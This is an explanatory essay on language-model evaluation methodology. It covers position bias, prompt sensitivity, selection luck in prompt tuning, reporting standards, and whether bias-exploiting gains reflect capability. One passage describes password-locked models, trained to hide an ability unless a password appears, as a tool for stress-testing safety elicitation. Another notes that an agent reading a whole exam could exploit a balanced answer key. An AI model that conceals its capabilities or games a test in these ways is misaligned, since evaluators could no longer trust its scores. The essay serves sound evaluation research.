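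The choice of which answer to change matters just as much. In its examples, CALM attaches the fake citation to the worse answer, assuming that judges favor answers with citations. Most newer judges instead favor the answer without the fake citation. With the citation on the worse answer, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59% to 94%, and with the citation on the better answer it fell to 27%. If a test used only the first arrangement, this strong reaction could look like good judgment. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so marking an answer down for one may sometimes be justified, but a judge that decides based on the citation is still not comparing the answers.

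RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can cause a similar problem. Its official script for AI judges randomises the order of the answers, but Norman and colleagues report that a standard loading program puts every preferred answer first. A judge that always picks the first answer would then score 100%.

A measure that corrects for chance exposes the fault. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between judge and key, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

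κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If the correct answer is "A" for every pair, the observed agreement is the share of pairs for which the judge chooses "A". The agreement expected by chance is the same, so κ is zero for any judge that chooses "B" at least once, however good it is. Norman and colleagues had predicted values near zero for this reason. After they randomised the order, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898, and the test could again distinguish good judges from poor ones.

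The rule for breaking ties can create a position bias. When a typed decision model gives both answers a probability of exactly 50%, the software has to return one of them, and for Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide it always returned the first. Tev1 produced 414 ties in about 15,000 answers. Lukassen and colleagues left them out because counting them would have made the software's default look like a preference of the model.

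## Should models be compared on one prompt, on many, or each on its best?

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave the model's MMLU score as 90.0% and GPT-4's as 86.4%. The two scores came from different procedures. Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times, and its answer was the majority choice if enough of the 32 attempts agreed. GPT-4 answered once, after five solved examples. Google's technical report also listed both models under both procedures:

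| Procedure | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one direct answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought, with voting | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 was 2.7 points ahead with direct answers and about as far behind with voting. The announcement put Gemini's better score next to GPT-4's worse one. Readers could not rerun the test either, because the report kept its prompt templates private, as did those for GPT-4, PaLM and LLaMA, according to Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*

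Google could have removed the mismatch by using one procedure for both models, but the winner would still have depended on which procedure it chose. An evaluator can treat models equally in three ways, each of which measures something different: give them all the same prompt, give them all the same large set of prompts, or put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each.

### The same prompt for every model

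Comparing models on one fixed prompt shows which does best on that exact prompt. It takes fewer runs than testing many prompts, and researchers can repeat the same test on new models years later. HELM, a benchmarking project from Stanford, deliberately chose simple, generic prompts. Its reason, quoted in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), was to steer developers towards models that need no "model-specific incantations".

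No prompt suits every model equally. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates and found that the best templates varied widely from model to model. This matters less on larger tests. Over all 57 subjects, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models' scores differed by around 10 points between the best and worst template. Some of that gap is due to chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average, but a ranking based on one subject and one template is still fragile.

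### Many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed scoring each model on a large set of paraphrased instructions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with around 200 paraphrases for most tasks, and defined three summary scores. MaxP is a model's accuracy with its best prompt and AvgP its average over all prompts. The third combines them:

CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)).

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a MaxP of 0.74, which tied for the highest, but an AvgP of only 0.17. Its CPS is 0.74 × (1 − (0.74 − 0.17)), or 0.32. A model with a MaxP of 0.60 and an AvgP of 0.55 would have a CPS of 0.57. A developer who will write one prompt and keep it should prefer Falcon, while a company whose customers write their own prompts should prefer the second model.

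These gaps are probably larger than they would be in a current test. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and answers to the BIG-bench tasks were marked correct only if they matched the reference exactly, so part of the effect comes from scoring. Each prompt was also tested on only 100 questions. The three scores are still useful because, unlike a single score, they distinguish between two kinds of user.

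Running hundreds of prompts on a full benchmark is expensive. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the cost with PromptEval, which asks only a small share of the possible combinations of prompt and question and predicts the rest. It assumes that

P(correct) = logistic(θ_i − β_j),

where θ_i measures how well prompt i works for the model and β_j how hard question j is. A prompt's estimated score combines the real marks for the questions it was used on with the predicted probabilities for the others. With 100 templates, this gives good estimates for the price of two to four ordinary runs. The result is a whole distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues read its median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. The extremes take more data to estimate than the median.

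PromptEval's formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question. Meincke and colleagues found otherwise when they tested two phrasings, each of which raised the success rate on some questions and lowered it on others. PromptEval still estimated whole-benchmark scores accurately, presumably because such effects largely cancel in an average, but its estimates for single questions would be unreliable.

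The same approach works for an AI judge. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different judging prompts, the ranking of four models of similar ability changed under 36% of the prompts.

An average over prompts also depends on which prompts are included. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their prompts, and human checkers accepted 90% of them for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the faulty prompts hardly changed the model rankings, so an evaluator can probably skip the checking. But a language model's paraphrases are not a sample of what people type, so a model could do well on them and badly with real users.

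Drawing the prompts at random from a private pool would also make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, developers have no incentive to improve on anything else, and that random selection reduces this problem. Their proof is about tasks, but the reasoning also applies to prompt templates, since developers cannot tune a model to a template they have not seen.

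### A prompt tuned for each model

Companies that build a product on a language model usually adjust the prompt to the model, so the relevant comparison for them is between the best systems they could build with each model. Safety tests of the most a model could do need a similar design.

Aali and colleagues measured how much this changes a leaderboard. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods. The first was HELM's standard prompt, which asks for the answer directly. The second put the same instruction into the layout of DSPy, a program for building prompts. The third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two also searched for good solved examples, and one of these, MIPROv2, rewrote the instructions as well. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent.

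| Model | HELM's prompt | DSPy layout | Step by step | Searched examples | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

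Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with HELM's prompt to 61.4% with the new layout and 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning. The two search methods together reached 66.3%, so almost all of the gain came from letting the models reason. Reasoning added only 164 tokens to the prompt, compared with more than 1,700 for each search method.

o3 Mini gained least because, as a thinking model, it already reasoned under HELM's prompt. HELM's prompt therefore compared one model that reasoned with five that did not, although all six received the same text. With step-by-step reasoning for everyone, o3 Mini's lead over Claude shrank from 6.1 points to 3.3.

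Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. These changes are all within single benchmarks, and the six models are in the same order in every column of the table above. Many of the changes are also tiny. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt and trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model had its best prompt. The margins of error are 2.4 to 3.1 points on each score, so neither lead is good evidence that one model is better.

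Of the 105 pairs of models across the seven benchmarks, 13 changed order. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, only one of these pairs had a lead larger than the combined margin of error both before and after. That was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen3 4B went from 3.8 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 7.7 points ahead. The evidence for changes in the size of the gaps is stronger than the evidence for changes in order. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini's 13-point lead over Claude disappeared once Claude could reason step by step.

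Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found that rankings changed far more. They tuned prompts for five unnamed models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five datasets from the software company SAP. They compared the rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for a full reversal. Tau averaged 0.23 when they tuned only the instructions and 0.36 when they tuned instructions and examples together. With five models, 0.23 means about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order, compared with 92 of 105 pairs in Aali and colleagues' results.

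Their tasks were more varied, including database queries, document extraction and open-ended advice, which may explain part of the difference. But they ran each optimisation only once, and several models scored so close together on the easier tasks that a small change can swap their ranks. It also seems odd that the best model on GSM8K after tuning was an open one with 8 billion parameters, ahead of three closed models and an open one with 123 billion. Better compliance with the required answer format could produce such a jump without any change in mathematical skill. In the document task, for instance, one model returned empty fields until the tuned prompt specified what to fill in.

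Sadjoli and colleagues recommend tuning a prompt for every model before any comparison meant to choose one for an application. This is sensible if each model gets the same tuning budget. Comparing a tuned score with an untuned one repeats the Gemini problem. On a test of following instructions, for example, tuning raised Qwen3 4B from 65.4% to 78.8%. Aali and colleagues compare this with leaderboard scores of 78.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and 81.7% for GPT-4o to show that a small model can look competitive, but nobody had tuned the prompts for the larger models.

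### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 questions, and all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so it will be about 77%. The extra 7 points are due to luck and will vanish on new questions. With 1,000 questions, the excess would be about 2 points.

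In a real test the prompts share their questions, which makes the luck smaller. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together and gives none of them an advantage. Only questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. If any two of K equally good prompts receive different marks on a share d of the n questions, the expected luck of the best one is about

κ × √( d / (2n) ),

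where κ is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16. This is a special case of a model by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Independent prompts with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of questions, which gives the 7 points above. If they differ on only 10%, the luck is 3.4 points.

This luck does not cancel when the evaluator picks the best prompt for each of two models, because one model's marks may change more between prompts than the other's. With ten prompts and 200 questions, a model whose marks differ between any two prompts on 20% of the questions gains 3.4 points by luck, while one whose marks differ on 4% gains 1.5. The less stable model therefore gets an unearned advantage of almost two points. The MaxP score has the same weakness. Even if marks differed on only 10% of questions, the best of 200 paraphrases on 100 questions would gain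 about 6 points by luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the chosen prompt on new questions.

Automatic prompt optimisation makes the problem worse because it tries many prompts and often scores them on few questions. Hu and Tang tested GEPA on Qwen3.5-4B. GEPA is an optimiser in which a language model rewrites the instructions after studying its mistakes. It chose among its candidate prompts using 16 validation questions, and Hu and Tang then scored the chosen prompt on 600 questions GEPA had not used.

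| Task | Gain on the 16 questions (points) | Gain on 600 new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not improve its prompts, partly because scoring each candidate on more questions left less of the budget for finding new candidates. The larger set did help MIPROv2, which searched a fixed pool of instructions. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

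Even 100 validation questions are too few to confirm a small improvement. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA compared nine candidate prompts on 100 questions that required information from several documents. The best of nine prompts with no real advantage would typically appear to gain 2.6 points by chance, and the actual gain was 1.3. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 6.0 points, more than chance would usually produce, and most of it carried over to new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder loss, with its 17 optimised prompts gaining an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions.

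The inflation can be modest when the evaluation set is large. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they chose the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. But a prompt that really is better will also score above the reference, which weights all the prompts that survived the search nearly equally. Another of their comparisons gives a cleaner estimate. They chose the prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged ten such splits, which lowered the result by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

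Small errors of this kind still matter for close decisions. With prompts from a random search on the mathematics questions, the best-prompt score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, judged against the same reference. Xu and colleagues' method, which also keeps selection and scoring separate, was right in 42.

A score can also mislead when the prompt really is better, if researchers don't count the labelled examples they used to choose it. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined claims that GPT-3 and similar models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt, which they didn't count. When Perez and colleagues allowed only five examples in total, including those used to choose the prompt, accuracy on factual questions was 5 to 7 points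 lower than with the best prompt. For most of the models, the prompt chosen with five examples beat a random one only about 56% of the time.

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare adjusting prompts until the desired result appears to p-hacking, the practice of trying statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. They write about researchers who use language models to analyse data, and their main advice is to avoid doing so. Someone comparing models has to use them, but can still follow the paper's other advice, which is to register the prompts in advance and record every later change. Prompt-hacking, like p-hacking, can be unintentional. An evaluator who revises a prompt because one model's score "looks wrong", and leaves the other models' prompts alone, has given that model more chances to find a prompt that suits it.

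### What evaluators do in 2026

Most public evaluators give all models the same prompt and repeat the test several times. Epoch AI, a research group, tests most models 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and shows the standard error next to each mean. It also publishes the prompt, reply and score for every question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, number of repeats and scoring method for each test in its index. *GPQA* in Inspect Evals, a library maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute, prompts models to reason step by step and runs every question four times by default.

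The model developer Liquid AI, for example, documents its prompt template, option shuffling and rule for extracting answers on its *GPQA Diamond* page. It samples five replies to each question.

Scores on the same benchmark can still come from different tests. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared four common testing libraries and found that they run GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are). Epoch measured 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 3 points, while the published score was 65%. It attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not find the exact cause, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

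Repeated runs reduce only one source of error. If a model answers a question correctly in a share r of runs, then for n questions and R runs

standard error² = (variance of r between questions) / n + (average of r × (1 − r)) / (n × R).

More runs shrink the second term, but only more questions shrink the first. At 55% accuracy on 198 questions, a single run has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If a third of the variance comes from randomness within questions, 16 runs reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, and further runs could reduce it by at most another tenth of a point. Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how the score depends on wording. An evaluator who can do 16 runs would learn more from 16 different prompts, each with its own order of options, because the runs would then average over wording and order as well as randomness.

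For most rankings of strong models on questions with short answers, a single prompt that lets every model reason is probably good enough, provided that the marking program can read the replies. Once models were prompted to reason, Aali and colleagues' averages hardly changed with further tuning. However, the models they tested are now old, and a paraphrase still lowered GPT-5's score by several points in Romanou and colleagues' test. When two models are only a few points apart, using many prompts is better. Tuning the prompt for each model is worth the effort when the buyer will do the same.

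### What to report

Whichever design an evaluator chooses, readers need the following details to interpret the scores:

- **Prompts.** The full text for every model, including system instructions, solved examples, temperature and thinking limit, together with the rule for extracting answers. For an average over prompts, also how the evaluator obtained them.
- **Search budget.** How many prompts the evaluator tried for each model, including by hand, and what the search cost. A difference in budget can create a difference in scores.
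- **Data used for tuning.** Which questions served to write or choose the prompts, and how many. The reported score should come from other questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions remove the average bias from a reported gain but leave a typical error of almost 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points takes several hundred.
- **Orders.** Whether the options, documents or competing answers appeared in a fixed, shuffled or balanced order, and whether repeated runs used new orders.
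- **Intervals.** A margin of error for each score that covers the choice of questions as well as the randomness between runs. If the evaluator tuned the prompts, repeating the search shows how much depends on a lucky run. Aali and colleagues, like Sadjoli and colleagues, searched only once.
- **Paired tests.** Models that answer the same questions should be compared question by question. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 78% on 1,000 questions. Treated as separate samples, the scores have a difference with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the first model alone is right on 50 questions and the second alone on 30, only those 80 matter. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that the first model is better with that prompt.

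## Does a score gained by exploiting a bias show a genuine capability?

Suppose a model scores 65% on a test with shuffled options, and 70% when a program first sorts the options by how likely they look. Both scores are reproducible, but people will disagree about which one measures the model's capability because they want different things from the test. A test designer wants to know how much law or chemistry the model knows, a company wants to know how well its product will work with the sorter included, and a safety evaluator wants to know the best performance anyone could get from the model.

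### Counting only what the test should measure

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the trait a test should measure. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on school testing in the United States, names two main threats to a test's validity. The test can miss important parts of the construct, or it can measure something else as well. A score that depends on the position of the right answer is a clear case of the second threat.

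*The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of test-wiseness as the capacity to use the features and format of a test, or the situation of taking it, to get a high score. This is a real skill, but a university that wants to admit good chemists learns less from a chemistry exam if the marks partly depend on test-wiseness.

Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, calculated how much one such trick could raise scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. The test's makers balanced the answer key so that each letter was correct about equally often within a section. A candidate could therefore answer the questions they knew, count how often they had used each letter, and choose the least used one for all the remaining questions.

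On a question with five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time. At the time, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so blind guessing gained nothing on average (0.20 − 0.80/4 = 0). Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 candidates at each of nine levels of knowledge on ten real tests. In the verbal part, candidates who used the trick guessed right 26% of the time if they knew half the answers and 32% if they knew 90%. The trick added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching.

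Bar-Hillel and Attali call balanced answer keys unfair because the benefit of exploiting them varies with how much a candidate knows. They recommend random keys, which no guessing strategy can beat. Their work led Israel's testing institute to switch to random keys in 1999.

Evaluators of language models usually put each question in a separate prompt, so a model can't count how often it has chosen each answer letter across the test. An AI agent that works through a whole exam file could. Placing each right answer at random would make the count useless. Asking each question with its answer options in every rotation also works, as long as the model never sees the rotations or the other questions together.

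The case for ignoring such gains is stronger for models than for people, because the evaluator often exploits the bias. A model that picks the odd one out among the TruthfulQA options is exploiting a pattern itself, but when an evaluator moves every right answer to A, a model that favours A scores higher without doing anything differently.

The same principle rules out some low scores. A mark lost for writing "Fifty years" instead of "50 years", for example, has nothing to do with reading comprehension. Test designers should therefore prefer the score least affected by things the test isn't meant to measure, which is sometimes the higher one.

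### Counting everything that runs in the product

The network in a language model only turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. Other software has to split the text into tokens and pick the output from the scores, and many products also add hidden instructions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that the boundary between a model and its surroundings is largely a matter of convention. They suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, and that very complex surrounding software in effect creates a new model.

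On this view, a sorter that runs before every request is as much a part of the system as the hidden instructions are. In Raimondi and Gabbrielli's tests, sorting the labels raised one model's accuracy from 37% to 49%. If a company used such a system to direct customers' messages, 12 more in every hundred would reach the right department, and the company would have no reason to care whether the improvement came from the model's grasp of language or from the order of the labels.

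Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised which vases are which. He has no general ability to detect forgeries, so he could not judge a new vase. An auctioneer who handles only the vases he has memorised could still sensibly employ him, because he has the ability that this job requires.

Gains from sorting may likewise shrink if the company adds labels, changes the sorter or switches to a model with less position bias. The company should therefore measure these gains under real conditions and attribute the 49% to the whole system. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it.

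### Looking for the most a model can do

In safety testing, underestimating a model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer may add unnecessary safeguards if a test overstates how much a model could help someone build a weapon, but may release the model without necessary ones if the test understates this. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore treats elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do.

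*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes an extreme case, in which models are trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The password has nothing to do with the question, so the improvement when it appears must come from an ability the model already had. A prompt can therefore raise a score a great deal without supplying any part of the answer.

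The EU's official guidance on complying with the AI Act includes thorough elicitation. This guidance is in the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. The underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

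Companies that sign the Code commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model and adapting computing time, tools and prompts. Their elicitation has to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions of its expected use. Their testing teams also need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to evaluate most of the risks.

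Under these duties, an evaluator may not simply report the highest score from any arrangement. The chapter also requires internal and external validity, so the evaluator needs good reason to think that the score reflects the capability and would hold outside the test. Someone who wants a model's help to make a toxin has no answer key, because anyone who had the answers would not need the model. A test that uses the key to place the right answers therefore overstates even the worst case. But a misuser could easily run a sorter or find a better prompt.

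Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight AI companies report about their tests. The reported methods include pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 is a sensible upper estimate for long written answers if the user can recognise a good one. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

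### Having an ability and showing it

Since the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, the internal knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the behaviour that others can observe. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* applies this distinction to language models. A test score measures performance, and the test's format can hide a model's competence or let the model answer correctly without it.

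Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied how a test format can hide an ability. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability under test. Babies of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand.

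Hu and Frank compared a more demanding test format with a less demanding one in each of four areas, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the demanding format required the model to choose the more correct of two sentences, which were presented in both orders. The other format measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046).

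Part of this pattern could arise without any hidden ability. In two of the areas, the model chose from a list in the less demanding format and had to write the answer in the other. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. It scores 32.5% when it chooses and 10% when it writes. A model that knows 80% scores 85% and 80%. The gap is 22.5 points for the weaker model and 5 for the better one, although neither has any hidden knowledge. The gap also shrinks in log-odds, the scale Hu and Frank used.

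The grammar test is better evidence, because guessing gives 50% in both formats. But the models had no instruction tuning, so the results do not show how large the gap is in 2026 chat models.

Harding and Sharadin focus on the opposite error, in which a model gives right answers without having the ability. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct but the model has not added anything. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. They call such an attempt "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions.

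They propose two checks for whether a model is attempting the task. The output should change when the task changes, for example from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, so the model that always outputs 57 fails this check. The output should also stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as "plus" in place of "+".

The order of the options is also an irrelevant detail, so a model that changes its choice after a reordering fails the second check on that question. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that fail and measures success on the rest. After the 30 questions on which its choice flips are discarded, the example model from earlier sections is right on 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%, compared with an expected score of 65% with shuffled options.

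Discarding the questions on which a model flips can make a biased model look better, because models tend to flip on the questions they are least sure about. A model that flipped on everything except the ten easiest questions could score 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions, and they do not treat the two checks as the only way to identify an attempt. A person who can't decide between two answers and picks the first has still tried to answer. For option order, it makes more sense to keep the flipping questions, average the marks over several orders, and report the flip rate.

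### Five tests for an arrangement

Harding and Sharadin propose comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, because a shared prompt can handicap some models more than others. They exclude conditions they call gerrymandered, such as a prompt containing information that the model can repeat to succeed. Five questions help evaluators decide whether a set of conditions is acceptable.

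- Does the arrangement need the right answer? If someone has to know the answer to prepare the input, the preparation can pass it on to the model.
- Is it available in use? A gain that no user could obtain does not predict how the model will perform for them.
- Does the gain vanish on meaningless questions? Random words contain no answer to find, so any gain that remains comes from a hint or from a pattern in the answer key.
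- Does the helper alone explain the score? An evaluator can run the sorter without the model, or try a simple rule such as "always answer A".
- Did rival models get equal effort? A gain can be genuine and still make a comparison unfair.

The table applies these questions to the main arrangements. The entries on meaningless questions are predictions, except for patterned examples, which Nowak and colleagues tested.

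| Arrangement | Needs the answer? | Available in use? | Gain on meaningless questions? | Helper alone enough? | Equal effort for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every right answer at the favoured letter | Yes | No | Remains | Yes, "always answer A" scores 100% | Possible, but the score is still invalid |
| Solved examples with the same answer letter as the test questions | Yes | Rarely | Remains | Yes, copying the letter scores 100% | Possible, but the score is still invalid |
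| Options sorted by similarity to the question | No | Yes | Vanishes | No, in the one case with enough data | Yes, if all models get an equally good sorter |
| Passage before the question | No | Usually | Vanishes | There is no helper | Yes, if the order is the same for all |
| Tuned prompt | Only for separate tuning questions | Yes | Vanishes, unless the prompt exploits the answer key | Depends on what the prompt contains | Only with equal search budgets |

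A score gained by moving every right answer to the letter the model favours fails the first four tests and is useful only as a measure of the bias.

Patterned examples are a less clear case. A model that answers B because the last five example answers were B shows a genuine ability to learn from its prompt, but no knowledge of the subject. That ability is useful in some applications. During a power cut, most messages to an electricity company will be about the same problem, so the labels of the last five messages are fair evidence about the next. In an exam with independent questions, a pattern can predict the next answer only if the evaluator has used the answer key to create it.

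The test with meaningless questions isn't enough for similarity sorting. If the right option is chosen at random from random words, the sorter can't favour it, so the gain should vanish just as it would for a better prompt. But on real questions the sorter does supply a guess about the answer, so evaluators also need to test the sorter's accuracy on its own. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's main sorter was too inaccurate to account for the whole score, but they did not report how accurate their more successful one was.

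Putting the passage before the question passes all five tests when the user or developer controls the format. Ok and Lee's experiments suggest that the opposite order makes it harder for a model to compare the options with the passage. That difficulty is a task demand in Hu and Frank's sense, so the higher score is the better measure of reading comprehension. The lower score still matters for a product where people type a question before pasting in a document.

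*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines assistance as a change in the input that improves performance, or reduces the work needed, while the system's stored state and input limit stay the same. Moving the passage and moving the right answer can both meet this definition, but only moving the right answer indicates which option to choose. Calling an arrangement "assistance" therefore does not settle whether its gain is genuine.

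Tuned prompts need closer checking because they can contain almost anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples work partly by helping a model attempt the right task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Both can reveal an ability the model already has. But if a stronger model writes the prompt, it may include a formula or fact that the tested model lacks, and part of the gain then comes from the stronger model. Reading the prompt is often enough to detect this.

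An automatic prompt search may also find patterns in the answer key. If B is right more often than the other letters, adding "choose B when in doubt" to the prompt could raise the score, even on meaningless questions with the same distribution of answers. Part of a tuned score can also come from luck in choosing the best of many prompts, and testing the chosen prompt on new questions would remove that part.

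### Is it a bias if the first option really is more likely?

The best objection to discounting the sorter's contribution is that the model is reasoning correctly. Once a sorter has put likely answers near the top, the first option is more likely to be right, so a sensible reader should favour it. People do something similar in exams. *Guess where*, by the same two researchers who studied the SAT, reports that people who write a single question tend to put the right answer in a middle position, by up to 3 or 4 to 1, and that people who answer such questions favour the middle to a similar degree. At a ratio of 3 to 1, each of the two middle options in a four-option question would be right 37.5% of the time, so a candidate with no other clue should pick one of them.

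Probability theory supports the objection. Let s(p) be the share of questions on which the sorter puts the right answer at position p, and suppose that the sorter's guess and the model's own judgement are independent evidence. Then

P(option is right) ∝ belief(option) × s(its position),

where the belief comes from the content alone. This has the same form as the formula behind prior correction, with s in place of the model's letter preference. A model with a fixed preference for a position therefore acts as if right answers appeared there more often.

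The sorter from the earlier example puts the right answer first on 50% of questions and third on 15%. Suppose X is listed first and Y third, and the content alone gives X a 40% probability of being right and Y 60%. Multiplying each probability by the rate for its position gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 for X and 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 for Y. X's probability is now 0.20 / 0.29, or 69%, so X is the better choice even though the content favours Y.

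But a model can choose the first option in a sorted list without reasoning about the order. A model that infers the answer from the order should stop favouring the first option when the list is random, and should favour the last if the list runs from worst to best, whereas a model with a fixed bias will favour the same position every time. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled, its option bias did not fall. That model is old, but the same check would work on a current one. An evaluator could vary the stated order and the actual order separately, and see whether the model's choices follow the stated order.

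Even if a model passed this check, the information in the order would still have come from the sorter. For someone who sees only the positions, the amount of information about the right answer is

information = log₂ K + Σ s(p) × log₂ s(p),

where K is the number of options. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely options. If every right answer is at A, the order of four options gives 2 bits, which is enough to identify the answer. The sorter in the example gives about 0.26 bits. Putting the passage first gives none, because it leaves the order of the options unchanged.

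Whether the 0.26-bit gain reflects the tested model's own capability depends on the sorter. If the sorter uses a separate model, the gain comes from the two models together. If it uses the tested model's own embeddings, the information was already in the model, and sorting brought it out indirectly, much like a better prompt. In that case, however, the sorter's guess and the model's judgement may overlap, so the formula above could count some evidence twice.

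For the model with scores of 65% and 70%, the test designer should report 65% as a measure of subject knowledge, but should choose a format that doesn't make the questions needlessly hard to read. The company can report 70% for its product if it names the sorter and tests it on real requests. The safety evaluator should treat 70% as a minimum and look for better arrangements, excluding any that depend on the answer. Otherwise "the most a model can do under any prompt" would include prompts that contain the answer, and any model able to copy text would score 100%.
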